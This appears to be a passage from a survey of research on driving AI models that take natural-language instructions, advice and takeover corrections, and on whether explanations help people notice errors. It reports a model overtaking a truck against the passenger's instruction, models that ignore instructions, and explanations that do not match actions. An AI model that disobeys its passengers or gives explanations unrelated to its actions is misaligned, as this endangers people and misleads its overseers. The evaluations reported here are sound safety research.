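Martinez-Sanchez and Greer recorded a passenger directing a driver and compared the directions with Google Maps prompts for the same 87 manoeuvres. The passenger used words such as "here" or "now" in 44% of cases and never gave a distance. The passenger's first instruction typically came 22.8 seconds before the car completed the manoeuvre, so a 20-second clip would often start too late to include it. Four people have since watched the recorded drives and written labels for them, but Martinez-Sanchez and Greer have not yet reported how these labels compare with the passenger's spoken directions as training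 data.

Instructions that reveal the correct motion help only if the network can use them. *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning* (Martinez-Sanchez, Roy and Greer, 2026) tested such instructions on OpenEMMA, a driving model that had not trained on them. Annotators had watched each clip and written what they would have told a taxi driver to produce that motion. After the researchers removed about twenty scenes with extreme errors, the average path error was 2.93 metres with the instructions and 2.88 without. The paper's reported improvement of 5.1% comes from choosing, for each scene, the annotator's sentence that gave the lowest error. The Honda network, by contrast, had trained on thousands of sentences that matched the drive, so it had the opportunity to learn how to use them.

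### Wrong advice and live driving

Kim and colleagues tested their network with correct advice and with no advice, but not with false advice, such as telling it to turn left where the driver had gone straight. If the steering had followed false advice, that would have shown that the network uses the meaning of advice and that a mistaken passenger could misdirect it. If the steering had hardly changed, the improvement with correct advice would need another explanation.

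Roy, Tandon and colleagues (2026), in *doPlan*, ran this kind of control on four current driving models, using 4,315 instructions. Each model planned a path from the same scene with no instruction, with the correct instruction, with an unrelated one from another drive, and with the correct one altered to request different behaviour, such as taking the left lane instead of the right. For every model, the average error with the altered instruction was within 10 centimetres of the error with the correct one. Alpamayo 2.0's error rose from 1.45 metres without an instruction to between 1.82 and 1.86 metres with one, whether or not the instruction was correct.

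A comparison with only the correct instruction could not have revealed this. The test is limited because the plans covered five seconds, and fewer than a tenth of the manoeuvres that Roy and colleagues could time began within that time. It also provides no direct evidence about the 2019 network, which was trained on its own kind of advice.

The 2019 network also did not drive a car. It predicted what a human driver would do in a recording, so its mistakes had no effect on the next frame. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained a variety of networks, measured their errors on recorded driving, and then let them drive in the CARLA simulator. The two results were only weakly related, and networks with the same prediction error could differ dramatically in how well they drove. The relation was especially weak for recordings of expert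 driving from a single forward-facing camera, the type of video in the Honda dataset.

Goal-oriented advice lowered the median error by 0.39 degrees at the steering wheel, but the median doesn't distinguish errors that add up from errors that cancel out. At 15 metres per second, an error of 0.39 degrees that is always in the same direction would move a car about 17 centimetres sideways in three seconds, and further after that. This assumes the car has 2.7 metres between its axles and its road wheels turn one degree for every 15 at the steering wheel. If the error kept switching between left and right, it would mostly cancel out.

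The problem persists with newer networks. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven driving models and found a rank correlation of only −0.36 between path error on recordings and driving score in a simulator. A negative correlation is expected, since lower errors should go with higher scores, but one this weak across seven models could easily be chance. Newer scores, which also check a planned path for collisions and progress, predicted the driving score much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight models.

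Kim and colleagues think their design best suits short, turn-by-turn advice, because each sentence in their data applied to a whole 20-second clip. They left two other kinds of advice to later work. One covers an entire ride, such as a request to drive gently, and the other sets a lasting rule, such as slowing down for a child's toy on the sidewalk.

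## Can advice be given once and kept as a rule?

Kim and colleagues tried in a 2020 paper to build a driving model that keeps advice as rules. The model learns observation-to-action rules during training, such as "if the road is wet, slow down", and applies them later without further advice. The rules improved its predictions when it also received the car's speed as input. But they came from descriptions of recorded drives, and nobody tested whether an instructor could add a new one. More recent studies make corrections last in other ways, by training the network to focus its attention where people look or by retraining it on moments when a human took over.

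### From an observation to a command

The model works in four steps:

1. The object-centric encoder turns the video into features, and an attention map weights them.
2. An observation generator writes what matters in the scene, such as "the road is wet".
3. An observation-to-action module turns that sentence into a command, such as "slow down".
4. The controller condenses the command into 256 numbers, multiplies the image features by them as in the 2019 design, and predicts the car's speed and its path over the next three seconds.

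The rules are in the third step. The module consists of two LSTMs, one that condenses the observation and one that writes the command word by word. Training minimises

$$-\sum_m\log p(a_m\mid a_{m-1},o_1,\dots,o_K)$$

where $o_1,\dots,o_K$ are the words of the observation and $a_m$ is word $m$ of the correct command. The formula contains no image, so the module can respond to a wet road only if the observation mentions it. It contains no list of rules either. The module learns which commands usually go with which observations, and an engineer cannot look up a single rule or delete it.

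A person can step in at several points:

| Stage | What the model writes by itself | What a person can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | "the road is wet" | A different observation, such as "the light is red", which the module turns into a command |
| Command | "slow down" | A different command, which goes straight to the controller |
| Training | Nothing | Pairs of observations and commands, from which the module learns lasting rules |

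In the 2018 model, the sentence explained a decision the controller had already made, so it could not affect that decision. Here the controller takes the command as an input. But it also receives the image features directly, so it could learn to ignore the command, as the driving VLAs often ignore their reasoning traces.

### What the rules did for the driving

Kim and colleagues started from the network with four fixed commands, then added the rules, and finally the object-centric encoder. The table shows the median average displacement error on BDD-X.

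| Model | With the car's speed as input | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed commands | 1.35 m | 2.28 m |
| Rules added | 0.81 m | 2.14 m |
| Rules and object-centric encoder | 0.65 m | 1.93 m |

With speed as an input, the rules reduced the error by 40%. Both easy and hard cases improved, with the 25th-percentile error falling from 0.66 to 0.45 metres and the 75th-percentile error from 2.76 to 1.61. Without speed, the rules reduced the median error by only 6%, and the model did slightly worse than the 2019 design.

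The likely reason is that a model without a speedometer makes large errors that no rule can fix. The six predicted points lie 0.5 to 3 seconds ahead, or 1.75 seconds on average. If the model's estimate of the car's speed is off by 1.2 metres per second, about 4 km/h, its points are off by 1.2 × 1.75 = 2.1 metres on average. A rule to slow down doesn't help much when the model can't estimate the car's current speed accurately.

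The 40% may not all come from the rules. The observation generator and the controller share the same weighted image features, and Kim and colleagues say this sharing encourages the model to attend to stop signs, traffic lights and pedestrians. Learning to describe the scene could therefore have improved the driving even if the controller did not use the commands, much as extra scene questions seem to have helped ORION. Running the trained controller with commands from the wrong scenes would separate the two effects, but the paper reports no such test.

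### Telling the car that the light is red

The simulator trial comes closer to such a test, because a person changed the text while the model was driving. Kim and colleagues moved the model, trained on real BDD-X video, into CARLA and gave it three tasks: stopping at red lights, stopping at red lights in heavy rain, and stopping at a stop marking. It had trouble with the last two. When the researchers gave it the observation "the light is red" in the rain and "there is a stop sign" at the marking, it failed less often. The paper shows the failure rates only in a bar chart, and its main text does not give the number of attempts.

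The car stopped more often when the sentence changed and the scene stayed the same. This is better evidence that the text affects the driving than any score for how well the sentences match human ones. But as with the 2019 network, the paper reports no test with false advice, such as "the light is red" at a green light.

The trial does not show that advice has a lasting effect. The model stopped once someone mentioned the red light, so it already had the rule that red means stop. It had missed the light in the rain, and the person supplied that observation for one junction. Nothing in the network changed, so the car is just as likely to miss the next red light in the rain.

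A hypothetical example shows why a better rule would have helped little. Suppose the observation generator mentions a red light in heavy rain 40% of the time, and the rest of the model stops the car 95% of the time when the light is mentioned. If the car stops only when the light is mentioned, it stops at 0.40 × 0.95 = 38% of red lights. A perfect rule would raise this to 40%, while a passenger who announces every red light would raise it to 95%. Matching that result without the passenger requires improving the part of the network that detects the light.

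### Rules that no instructor wrote

Kim and colleagues describe their rules as advice from people such as driving instructors, but they trained the module on BDD-X, using the annotators' explanations as observations and their descriptions of the driver's actions as commands. "The car slows down because the road is wet" becomes an example of the rule that a car should slow down on a wet road. The annotators were describing what a driver had done and did not intend to give a rule for future driving.

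Unlike an instructor's rules, rules made this way follow common practice and depend on what annotators chose to mention. If most drivers roll through stop signs, the module can learn to do the same, whereas an instructor would forbid it. An annotator mentions a wet road when it seems to explain the driver's action, but probably leaves it out when the driver continues at normal speed. The module therefore sees few examples of wet roads where slowing down was unnecessary.

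The generated pairs look sensible. Observations that begin "the road is wet" tend to be paired with commands that the car maintain a slow speed. The observations scored 98.2 on CIDEr-D against the annotators' explanations, compared with 69.5 for the best 2018 model, but a high score doesn't show that the observations include a hazard whenever there is one.

To test lasting advice, an instructor would have to write a rule that is missing from BDD-X, such as slowing down for a child's toy on the sidewalk. The researchers could retrain the module on that rule and then try the car on new streets, some with a toy and some without. Kim and colleagues say the module can learn from a different dataset than the rest of the model, which would make this practical. But the observation generator would also have to learn to mention toys, which requires pictures as well as the written rule.

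The project's 2021 article in *Applied AI Letters*, *Towards Explainable and Advisable Model for Self-driving Cars*, brings together researchers from the 2018, 2019 and 2020 papers. Its abstract repeats the 2020 abstract almost word for word and describes no new kind of advice. The main addition is a sentence stating that BDD-X contains "ground-truth human explanations", though these are often rationalizations.

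### Training a network to look where people look

If a network misses something, a person can show it where to look. Eye tracking makes this cheap, because drivers look at what matters to them anyway. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, used it against causal confusion, the fault of the network that brakes when the dashboard lamp comes on. They recorded 71 minutes of human driving in CARLA with an eye tracker under the monitor. For each image, they made a gaze map that is bright where the driver was looking at that moment and fainter where the driver looked shortly before or after. Training then minimises

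$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert m_i-g_i\rVert^2$$

where $g_i$ is the gaze map for image $i$, $m_i$ is a map of how active the network's last convolutional layer is in each place, $N$ is the number of images and $M$ the number of points in each map. The second term grows when the network is active where the driver did not look, or inactive where the driver did. The finished network drives without an eye tracker.

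The researchers also have to check the driving, because a map that resembles human gaze doesn't show what the steering depends on. The gaze-trained network's driving score was 8.2% better than that of plain imitation on routes from the training data, and 8.5% better on unseen routes with new combinations of weather and lighting. They trained only one network per method, so the exact figures could partly be due to luck.

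Their test on 15 Atari games targets the fault more directly. In one version, they added an indicator of the player's previous action to the picture, a shortcut much like the dashboard lamp. Gaze training improved the average score over plain imitation by 27.1% when the indicator was present and by 13.0% when it was absent. The larger gain with the indicator is what one would expect if gaze teaches the network to ignore it, since the players had no reason to look at it.

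Gaze can't fix every shortcut. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say their method does not address shortcuts over time, where a network repeats what it has just been doing. Relying on the speedometer or the car's recent path is a shortcut of that kind, and gaze can't correct it because there is no part of the image to steer the network's attention away from.

New weather is also a fairly mild change. *AEGIS* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a network in a different town. It recorded the gaze of 20 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator and used the recordings to guide the attention of a network that learned to drive by trial and error. The network learned to follow another car on narrow rural roads and was then tested in a mountainous town with highways. The paper reports that gaze guidance made the network more robust in unfamiliar scenes.

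People can also mark the important object by hand, as in *FocusDrive* (Liu, Ke and colleagues, 2026). One annotator reviewed objects proposed by software and marked the one that mattered in 13.1% of the training scenes. The marked object was a vehicle in 84% of these scenes and a pedestrian in 3%. The model learned to name the object and locate it in the image before writing a plan and a path.

Liu and colleagues then tested the model on 12,146 separate scenes without marks. Its planning score, which combines safety, progress and comfort, was 88.9 out of 100, compared with 87.6 for a similar model that reasoned only in words. After reinforcement learning, the scores were 91.1 and 90.2. The advantage carried over to new scenes, but it was small. Some of it came from the way the model points to places in the image, since a version that learned from the same marks but wrote the location as coordinates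 scored 88.3.

Neither driving study compares human choices with bad ones, so some of the gain could come from making the model concentrate on any part of the image. *GazeAct* (2026) ran this control on robot manipulation tasks. It trained attention towards real human gaze, the centre of the image, the whole image evenly, or areas that a standard program marked as eye-catching. Real gaze gave the highest success rate on every task, so where people had looked mattered, at least for those robots.

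### Retraining on moments when a human took over

A takeover is a correction that a driver makes without having to explain it. The car records what its network planned and what the driver did instead, and engineers can add both to the training data. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) attributes the shortage of academic research on learning from takeovers to the lack of public recordings, and uses a rule-based program in CARLA in place of the human driver. *CoReVLA* (2025) had people take over from a driving VLA in an immersive simulator.

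*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 11,162 real takeovers from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. A network trained to copy the recorded paths would learn to make the mistake first and correct it afterwards. If a driver takes over four seconds into a six-second path, the first four seconds record the network's own mistake and the last two record the human correction.

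Ren and colleagues therefore also make versions in which the correction comes earlier:

$$\tau_j(s)=p(s+\Delta_j)-p(\Delta_j)$$

Here $p(s)$ is the car's recorded position $s$ seconds from now, and $\Delta_j$ is a shift of 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. With a shift of 1.5 seconds, the correction in the example begins after 2.5 seconds instead of 4. The subtraction moves the path so that it starts at the car's present position.

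Correcting earlier is not always better, and some of the shifted paths leave the road. A separate scoring network therefore compares the shifted paths with variations of the driving network's own plans. The method replaces the recorded path only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if another path scores clearly higher. It replaced about a third of the training targets in that period.

To test whether the fix worked in other takeover scenes, the researchers kept some out of training and rebuilt them in a simulation with realistic camera images. The table shows how often each network drove through them without a collision or other failure.

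| Type of scene | Before retraining | Copying the recorded path | Corrections moved earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 86.9% | 84.9% | 92.7% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 61.4% | 79.0% | 82.5% |
| Passing an obstacle against oncoming traffic | 40.8% | 38.8% | 51.0% |
| Junction | 67.7% | 74.1% | 77.3% |
| Left turn across traffic | 42.6% | 63.8% | 72.3% |
| All 587 scenes | 70.9% | 75.3% | 81.6% |

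The full method succeeded in about 63 more scenes than the original network, and copying succeeded in about 26 more. Copying seems to have lowered performance in two types of scene, but the drops amount to about five cut-in scenes and one obstacle scene, so they may be due to chance.

This is a stronger check than a lower error on recordings, but the other road users repeat their recorded movements and do not react to the car. All the test scenes also come from takeovers, so the results don't show whether the retrained network still drives as well as before on ordinary roads where nobody had needed to step in.

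*Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this second gap matters. The researchers retrained a driving VLA on a mixture of takeovers and its original training data. The results were best with 20% takeover data, declined as the share rose, and were worst with takeovers alone. Training on corrections can evidently make a network lose skills it already had, so a developer has to test old skills along with new ones.

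Their method also reintroduces verbal advice. In the second before a takeover, nobody has yet shown the network the right action, so the method supplies only a sentence. Before a likely collision, this is a warning such as "Stop now to avoid a collision". The network learns to write the warning from the images that preceded its mistake, and it has separately learned to match its driving to its words. In the 2020 trial, by contrast, a person had to supply the missing observation each time.

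Adding these warnings increased the average time to collision from 7.53 to 7.99 seconds. This is the time left before the car would hit a road user ahead if both kept their speed. The driving score rose only from 86.73 to 87.25. The full method, with three rounds of retraining, scored 89.72, compared with 84.79 for the original model, on routes not used to collect the takeovers. The "expert" that took over was again a program with perfect knowledge of the simulated scene. It steps in by fixed criteria, such as a collision predicted within a second, so Gao and colleagues did not have to deal with the late and needless takeovers that Ren and colleagues describe in human drivers.

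## Do current driving models follow spoken instructions, and can they refuse bad ones?

Current driving VLAs rarely carry out a passenger's instruction when the scene allows more than one safe choice. Researchers have hardly tested whether these models refuse dangerous requests. Most studies give the model typed text, which leaves out speech recognition errors.

### Why a model learns to ignore instructions

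Suppose a recorded driver stops at a red light, and an annotator labels the clip "stop at the light". A network can learn to stop from the image alone, so the sentence adds nothing. If $S$ is the scene, $L$ the instruction and $A$ the driver's path, then

$$P(A\mid S,L)=P(A\mid S)$$

whenever the scene already determines the path.

An instruction helps only where the driver had a real choice. Imagine 1,000 clips, 50 of which show a junction where drivers turn left as often as they go straight. A network that ignores every instruction can be right in the other 950 clips and in about half of these 50, or 97.5% overall. Training therefore does little to make the network use the instructions.

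### SimLingo: several futures for one scene

Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SimLingo*, tackled this by giving the same image several correct paths, each with its own instruction. They call the method Action Dreaming. It works on saved moments from the CARLA simulator:

1. A program picks a new behaviour, such as braking, changing lanes, reaching a certain speed or driving into a traffic cone.
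2. A simple model of vehicle motion computes the path the car would take.
3. The program replays the recorded movements of the other road users and checks for collisions.
4. It stores the path with a matching instruction, a mark for safe or unsafe, and a sentence about whether the car can carry out the request and, if not, why.

The image no longer determines the path, so the model has to use the instruction. Zhang and colleagues later applied the same principle to Commit2Drive's own decisions.

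SimLingo followed 73% of instructions in scenes from a town left out of training. A version trained only on the simulator's built-in commands followed 28% according to the paper's text, or 25% according to its table. That version followed 3% of lane-change instructions.

The 73% comes from planned paths that no car drove, and some of the criteria are lenient. A lane change counts as successful if the path ends closer to the requested position than to the expert driver's position. With lanes 3.5 metres apart, a path that ends 1.8 metres to the side, roughly on the lane line, would pass.

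When a switch in the prompt is on, the model should follow any instruction, including one to crash, which lets researchers test its understanding without moving a car. It should reject unsafe instructions when the switch is off. Renz and colleagues trained the model equally often in both modes, but they do not report how many unsafe requests it rejected or how many safe ones it rejected by mistake.

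### LMDrive's misleading instructions

*LMDrive* (Shao, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested an earlier model on bad instructions in simulation. Its benchmark gives the car a misleading instruction about 5% of the time, such as "change to left lane" on a single-lane road. Each one lasts one or two seconds, and the car should drive safely until the next correct instruction arrives.

LMDrive predicts where to drive and whether it has finished its current instruction. To teach it to reject misleading instructions, Shao and colleagues labelled each one "completed" about a second after it appeared, so the model learns to drop the instruction without explaining what is wrong with it.

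In one example, LMDrive received an instruction to turn right from a left-turn-only lane, and it slowed down and planned a safe path. The main results combine bad instructions with ordinary driving, so they don't show how often LMDrive handled the bad ones safely. A model that reacts slowly can also easily pass the test by accident. At 10 metres per second, the car travels only 10 metres during a one-second instruction, so the instruction may end before the model responds, and the model will appear to have rejected it.

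### Opposite instructions in the same scene

A car that turns left when told to may have been about to turn left anyway. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs each scene twice from the same starting point, with two feasible but incompatible instructions, such as "turn left" and "go straight". It uses 64 such pairs in CARLA, with three wordings of each instruction, for 384 runs per model.

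To succeed, the car had to complete the whole request safely. For example, if asked to park in space B204, it had to stop inside that space at the right angle for long enough. The last column below uses looser criteria that You and colleagues defined for each task.

| Model | Single instructions completed | Both of a pair completed | Both, by looser criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 12.2% | 0% | 18.2% |
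| Alpamayo 1.5 | 8.1% | 1.0% | 30.7% |
| SimLingo | 7.8% | 1.0% | 35.9% |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0-4B | 1.8% | 0% | 3.1% |
| OneVL | 0.5% | 0% | 3.7% |
| Impromptu-VLA | 0.3% | 0% | 6.3% |

The six models completed 118 instructions, and in 110 of those cases (93.2%) the same model failed the opposite instruction. You et al. present this as evidence that the models mostly repeat a preferred behaviour. The percentage is weaker evidence than it looks because success was so rare. A model that succeeded in a random 8% of its runs would also fail the opposite instruction 92% of the time.

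Results under the looser criteria also suggest that some failures came from poor execution. SimLingo met these criteria for both instructions in more than a third of the pairs. It succeeded when told "Turn left at this intersection", but with two other wordings of the same request, it met the looser criterion and failed on safety.

A more direct measure is how much the car's behaviour changed with the instruction. You et al. tested this with 30 pairs of instructions, most of them about speed, in reconstructions of real roads. One pair asked for 3–7 km/h in one run and 8–12 km/h in the other. In the typical speed pair, Alpamayo 1.5's speed differed by only 0.21 km/h between the two runs, compared with 3.51 km/h for SimLingo. Alpamayo 1.5 had no collisions and never left the road in these scenes, but it did not complete both instructions in any pair. A large change in speed doesn't show that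 a model followed its instructions either, since Impromptu-VLA's speed changed even more than SimLingo's and it completed no instructions in these scenes.

Alpamayo 1.5 also shows the risk of judging a car by its stated reasons, which can match its actions even when both go against the passenger's instruction. Given the instruction "Do not overtake; remain behind the slow truck", the model generated text saying that it was completing a pass, and it passed the truck.

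Requests with several steps were even harder. The models failed all 504 runs that required them to visit places in order, choose a fallback if a space was occupied, or return to a remembered place.

No model completed both instructions of a pair under all three wordings. Each wording had only one run, so some of the variation may not be due to language. *ICR-Drive* (2026) also varied the wording while keeping the route and random seed fixed, and found that seemingly minor changes could affect safety and how a drive ended.

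Requests about personal style, such as "drive gently", pose a related problem because they have to last for a whole trip. *Drive My Way* (2026), which You and colleagues cite, adapts a driving VLA to both lasting preferences and immediate requests about style. Their own tests of lasting instructions cover narrower behaviour, such as staying within a speed range or behind another vehicle. The best model in those tests, LMDrive, completed only 23% of single instructions.

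### Six dangerous requests

You et al. also gave each model six requests that it should not carry out as stated. Two were to park in an occupied space. The other four were to overtake unsafely, follow less than a second behind another vehicle, drive too fast for the road, and cut in dangerously. Depending on the case, the correct response was to refuse, fall back on a safe action, or follow a safer version of the request.

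| Model | Stayed safe | Did what it should not | Gave the correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 5 of 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1 of 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0-4B | 1 of 6 | 0 | 1 |
| SimLingo | 0 of 6 | 0 | 0 |
| OneVL | 0 of 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Impromptu-VLA | 0 of 6 | 1 | 0 |

The models performed the forbidden action in only 3 of 36 runs, but they stayed safe in only 7. Failing to obey therefore doesn't amount to refusing, since a car can fail to reach the occupied space and still hit something on the way. SimLingo's result is the most disappointing because its training included rejecting unsafe requests, though six cases are too few to rank the models.

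All three correct responses were refusals, but even these are hard to interpret because You et al. did not pair the dangerous requests with similar harmless ones, such as parking in an empty space. Without that comparison, a model that ignores every instruction can look like one that refuses bad ones. None of the six cases tested whether a model would ask the passenger what they meant, and the models had no way to reply in words.

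### What Tesla drivers can say to their cars

Tesla's cars accept spoken requests about the route, but as of July 2026 drivers could not use speech to direct Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which drives the car while they supervise. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *马斯克：Grok语音控制特斯拉FSD功能将在3个月左右推出* (2026) that a late-2025 update let the company's voice assistant, Grok, add stops and change the route. A spring 2026 update added location-based reminders, such as one to buy orange juice on the way home.

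Drivers had to use the indicator to influence which way Tesla's FSD turned. In June 2026, Elon Musk estimated that voice control would arrive in about three months. In July, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, replied "Working on it" to a request for the feature, as IT之家 reported in *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能，未来可像与司机对话般指挥自动驾驶* (2026). Tesla had not announced a launch date.

The site's examples of future commands include turning left at a stop sign instead of going straight, and parking away from other cars. These are requests about where to go, not corrections of errors such as missing a cyclist or stopping for an obstacle that isn't there. The driver of a supervised car can correct such errors with the pedals and steering wheel, but a robotaxi passenger may be able to do so only by speaking.

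### "Go, it's clear"

A car might be waiting to turn left across traffic while a parked van partly blocks its cameras. From this limited view, the car estimates a 10% chance that something is coming. The passenger says "go, it's clear", but a motorcycle is approaching behind the van.

How much the car should trust the passenger depends on what the passenger can see. Let $q$ be the car's estimate that something is coming, $a$ the chance that the passenger says "clear" when the road is clear, and $b$ the chance that they say it when the road is not. After hearing "clear", the car should put the danger at

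$$\frac{qb}{qb+(1-q)a}$$

Suppose $a$ is 95%. A passenger with a good view might say "clear" only 2% of the time when the motorcycle is there, which would reduce the danger from 10% to about 0.2%. If the van blocks the passenger's view too, they will say "clear" just as often when the motorcycle is there as when it isn't, so $b$ is also 95% and the danger stays at 10%.

A car that always obeyed the passenger would turn in front of the motorcycle the passenger didn't see. One that always overrode the passenger would avoid that crash, but it would also keep waiting when a passenger with a good view was right to say go, or when its vision system had misidentified a shadow as a vehicle. Even the 0.2% rate means about one dangerous turn in 430, so good advice alone may not justify going.

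One way to refuse bad instructions is to set hard limits, so that the passenger can choose only among actions that the car considers safe and legal. Commit2Drive limits its own decisions in a similar way. Its perception system describes the scene in short sentences, which rule out actions such as accelerating towards a nearby red light. These exclusions apply only to the stated decision, and nothing blocks a path that departs from it. Zhang and colleagues also let separate rules, such as ones based on the time to a collision, replace the model's decision without retraining.

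A firm limit blocks "go" if the cameras detect the motorcycle, however often the passenger repeats the instruction. The limit isn't triggered if the cameras miss the motorcycle, and if they detect a vehicle that isn't there, it blocks "go" even though the passenger is right to correct the car.

An instruction can also be correct when the passenger speaks but unsafe by the time the car acts on it. Suppose a passenger says "go" for a turn that takes three seconds, when an approaching car is 60 metres away and travelling at 15 metres per second. The approaching car will arrive in four seconds, so if the self-driving car takes 1.5 seconds to process the instruction, only 2.5 seconds remain for the turn. *Vision and Language* (2026) proposes treating instructions as soft constraints that must still satisfy traffic rules, and checking them again as the scene changes. That would catch this error,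 provided the self-driving car can see the other vehicle.

The waiting car could ask whether the passenger can see past the van. This is more useful than asking "are you sure?", because the answer bears on $b$, the number that matters most. Questions would also help with vague requests such as "over there", and with words that the speech system misheard. Asking works best when the car has stopped, since a car moving at 15 metres per second travels 45 metres during a three-second exchange. *ICR-Drive* calls for safeguards that catch conflicting instructions without rejecting harmless changes in wording. Too many questions would annoy passengers, much as too many refusals would.

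**Accepting only warnings.** A car could act on "stop, there's a motorcycle" and ignore "go, it's clear". Mistakes would then usually cost time instead of causing a crash. LMDrive provides some evidence that warnings help. Shao and colleagues compared its driving with and without notices such as "watch for walkers up front", using two different language models:

| Events per kilometre | First model, without and with notices | Second model, without and with notices |
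|---|---|---|
| Collisions with vehicles | 0.33, 0.17 | 0.30, 0.15 |
| Red-light violations | 0.92, 0.50 | 1.18, 0.56 |
| Car blocked | 0.22, 0.27 | 0.19, 0.19 |

Unlike the 2019 advice network, LMDrive controlled a simulated car, so its actions changed what happened next. When it received notices about danger, its collisions with vehicles and red-light violations fell by roughly half. But the benchmark issued these notices when dangerous events occurred, and Shao and colleagues did not test false or late ones. They removed notices from 75% of the training clips, partly to keep the model from becoming overcautious.

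*Vision and Language* points out that overcaution can itself be dangerous, because other road users need a car to behave predictably. A false warning on a fast road could cause a rear-end collision, and a malicious passenger could stop the car repeatedly. A car that accepts only warnings also stays stuck whenever "go" is the right advice, unless someone else, such as a remote assistant, can help it move.

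## Do explanations help people see when the car is wrong?

Explanations often make people trust a self-driving car more. There is much less evidence that they help people notice its errors, partly because the car makes no errors in most studies.

Someone who hears a car's reasons might trust it more, predict its behaviour better, or notice more of its errors. Manufacturers care about trust because people avoid cars they distrust. Someone supervising the car needs to predict its behaviour and notice its errors, because extra trust only delays their reaction when the car is about to hit something.

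Take a hypothetical car that makes 100 decisions, 10 of them wrong, and a supervisor who can step in at any of them:

| Explanations | Errors caught, of 10 | Needless interventions, of 90 | All interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| Reassuring | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Informative | 9 | 3 | 12 |

Both kinds of explanation halve the number of interventions, and both would probably raise trust as measured by a questionnaire. But the supervisor who hears reassuring explanations misses seven errors, while the one who hears informative explanations misses one. To tell the two kinds apart, a study has to include errors by the car and count how many of those errors people catch.

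### Twenty judges in Berkeley

In 2020, Kim and colleagues measured people's trust in a car driven by their model with observation-to-action rules in the CARLA simulator. Twenty judges rated their trust from 1 to 5 in three cases: the car's behaviour alone, the behaviour with attention maps and written explanations, and the same material before and after a person advised the car.

The maps and text raised trust slightly, and seeing the car take advice raised it more. The judges also agreed that the advice had improved the system. The paper calls the effect of advice significant, but its main text shows the ratings only as bar charts, with no averages or statistical test.

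The judges may not have been right to trust the car more. The advice helped the car at one red light in the rain but did not make it any better at detecting the next one. A judge who understood this might reasonably trust the car less on a wet day with nobody there to help. Kim and colleagues didn't ask the judges to predict whether the car would stop at another light, or to pick out the runs in which it was about to fail, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the added trust was justified.

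### What the car says, and when

The wording of a message can change how people drive, even when the car is always right. *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) put 64 students in a simulator with a car that braked by itself for obstacles but left the rest of the driving to them. About a second before braking, the car gave one group a "how" message ("Car is braking"), another a "why" message ("Obstacle ahead"), and a third both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead"). A fourth group heard no message.

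Students who heard only the "how" message ("Car is braking") ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard the "why" message. Koo and colleagues suggest that the "how" message alone made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to their own steering.

The combined message led to the safest driving but left drivers feeling worst. The mood finding is less secure, because the printed scores support it only if higher numbers mean a worse mood, and the paper describes its scale the opposite way. I'd also treat the safety result with some caution, since it was the only significant difference among six measures of driving. The car braked only for real hazards, so the study doesn't show whether any message would help a driver notice needless braking.

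Timing also affects trust. Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, had 32 people try four versions of a simulated car: one that gave no explanation, one that explained before acting, one that explained afterwards, and one that explained and then asked for approval. People trusted and preferred the car more when it explained before acting, but their anxiety and mental workload did not differ. Du and colleagues also describe a 2018 experiment by Körber and others in which explanations given after the car asked the driver to take over made people feel they understood the car better but did not significantly raise their trust.

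*Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) describes a study on real roads in which an experimenter stood in for the automated system. Riders preferred explanations at risky moments to continuous ones.

In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) tested a more selective car on 41 passengers in virtual reality. One version spoke at every event. The other spoke at once, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on how important the event was and whether the passenger was busy with a phone. The selective version lowered the average interruption rating from 3.71 to 2.14 on a seven-point scale, and trust stayed almost the same (4.95 and 4.96).

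When a pedestrian crossed in full view, though, passengers rated the car's communication 4.71 for usefulness if it spoke and 2.39 if it didn't. Some wanted confirmation that the car had also detected the pedestrian, and one said that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". A message is evidence of detection only if the car would have stayed silent after missing the pedestrian, but in this study the voice was a recording that played on cue.

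Language models can now write such messages on the spot. Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026), in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, use them to interpret a passenger's request, decide when an explanation is needed and write a short, safety-oriented one. Their abstract reports how well the car drove and switched between fast, comfortable and stopping modes, but not whether passengers understood the car better.

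### Wrong explanations, faultless driving

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond when a self-driving car drives correctly but explains its driving incorrectly. They showed 232 people videos of a simulated car, with three versions of each scene. In one scene, the car braked for a pedestrian. One version explained this accurately, another gave the wrong reason (braking for a cyclist), and the third gave the wrong action and reason (merging right because of a cyclist). People rated the car from 0 to 10 and chose between relying on it and taking control.

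| Explanation | Satisfaction with it | Confidence in the driving | Would rely on the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 6.38 | 5.16 | 37% |
| Right action, wrong reason | 3.13 | 3.68 | 24% |
| Wrong action and wrong reason | 2.20 | 2.84 | 16% |

People evidently noticed the errors and lost confidence in the driving, even though it was identical in all three versions. Whether they were right depends on how the explanation is produced. If it mentions a cyclist because the planner misclassified a pedestrian, the error reveals a fault that could affect the driving later, but if a separate network with no influence on the driving writes the explanation, the error reveals only a fault in that network.

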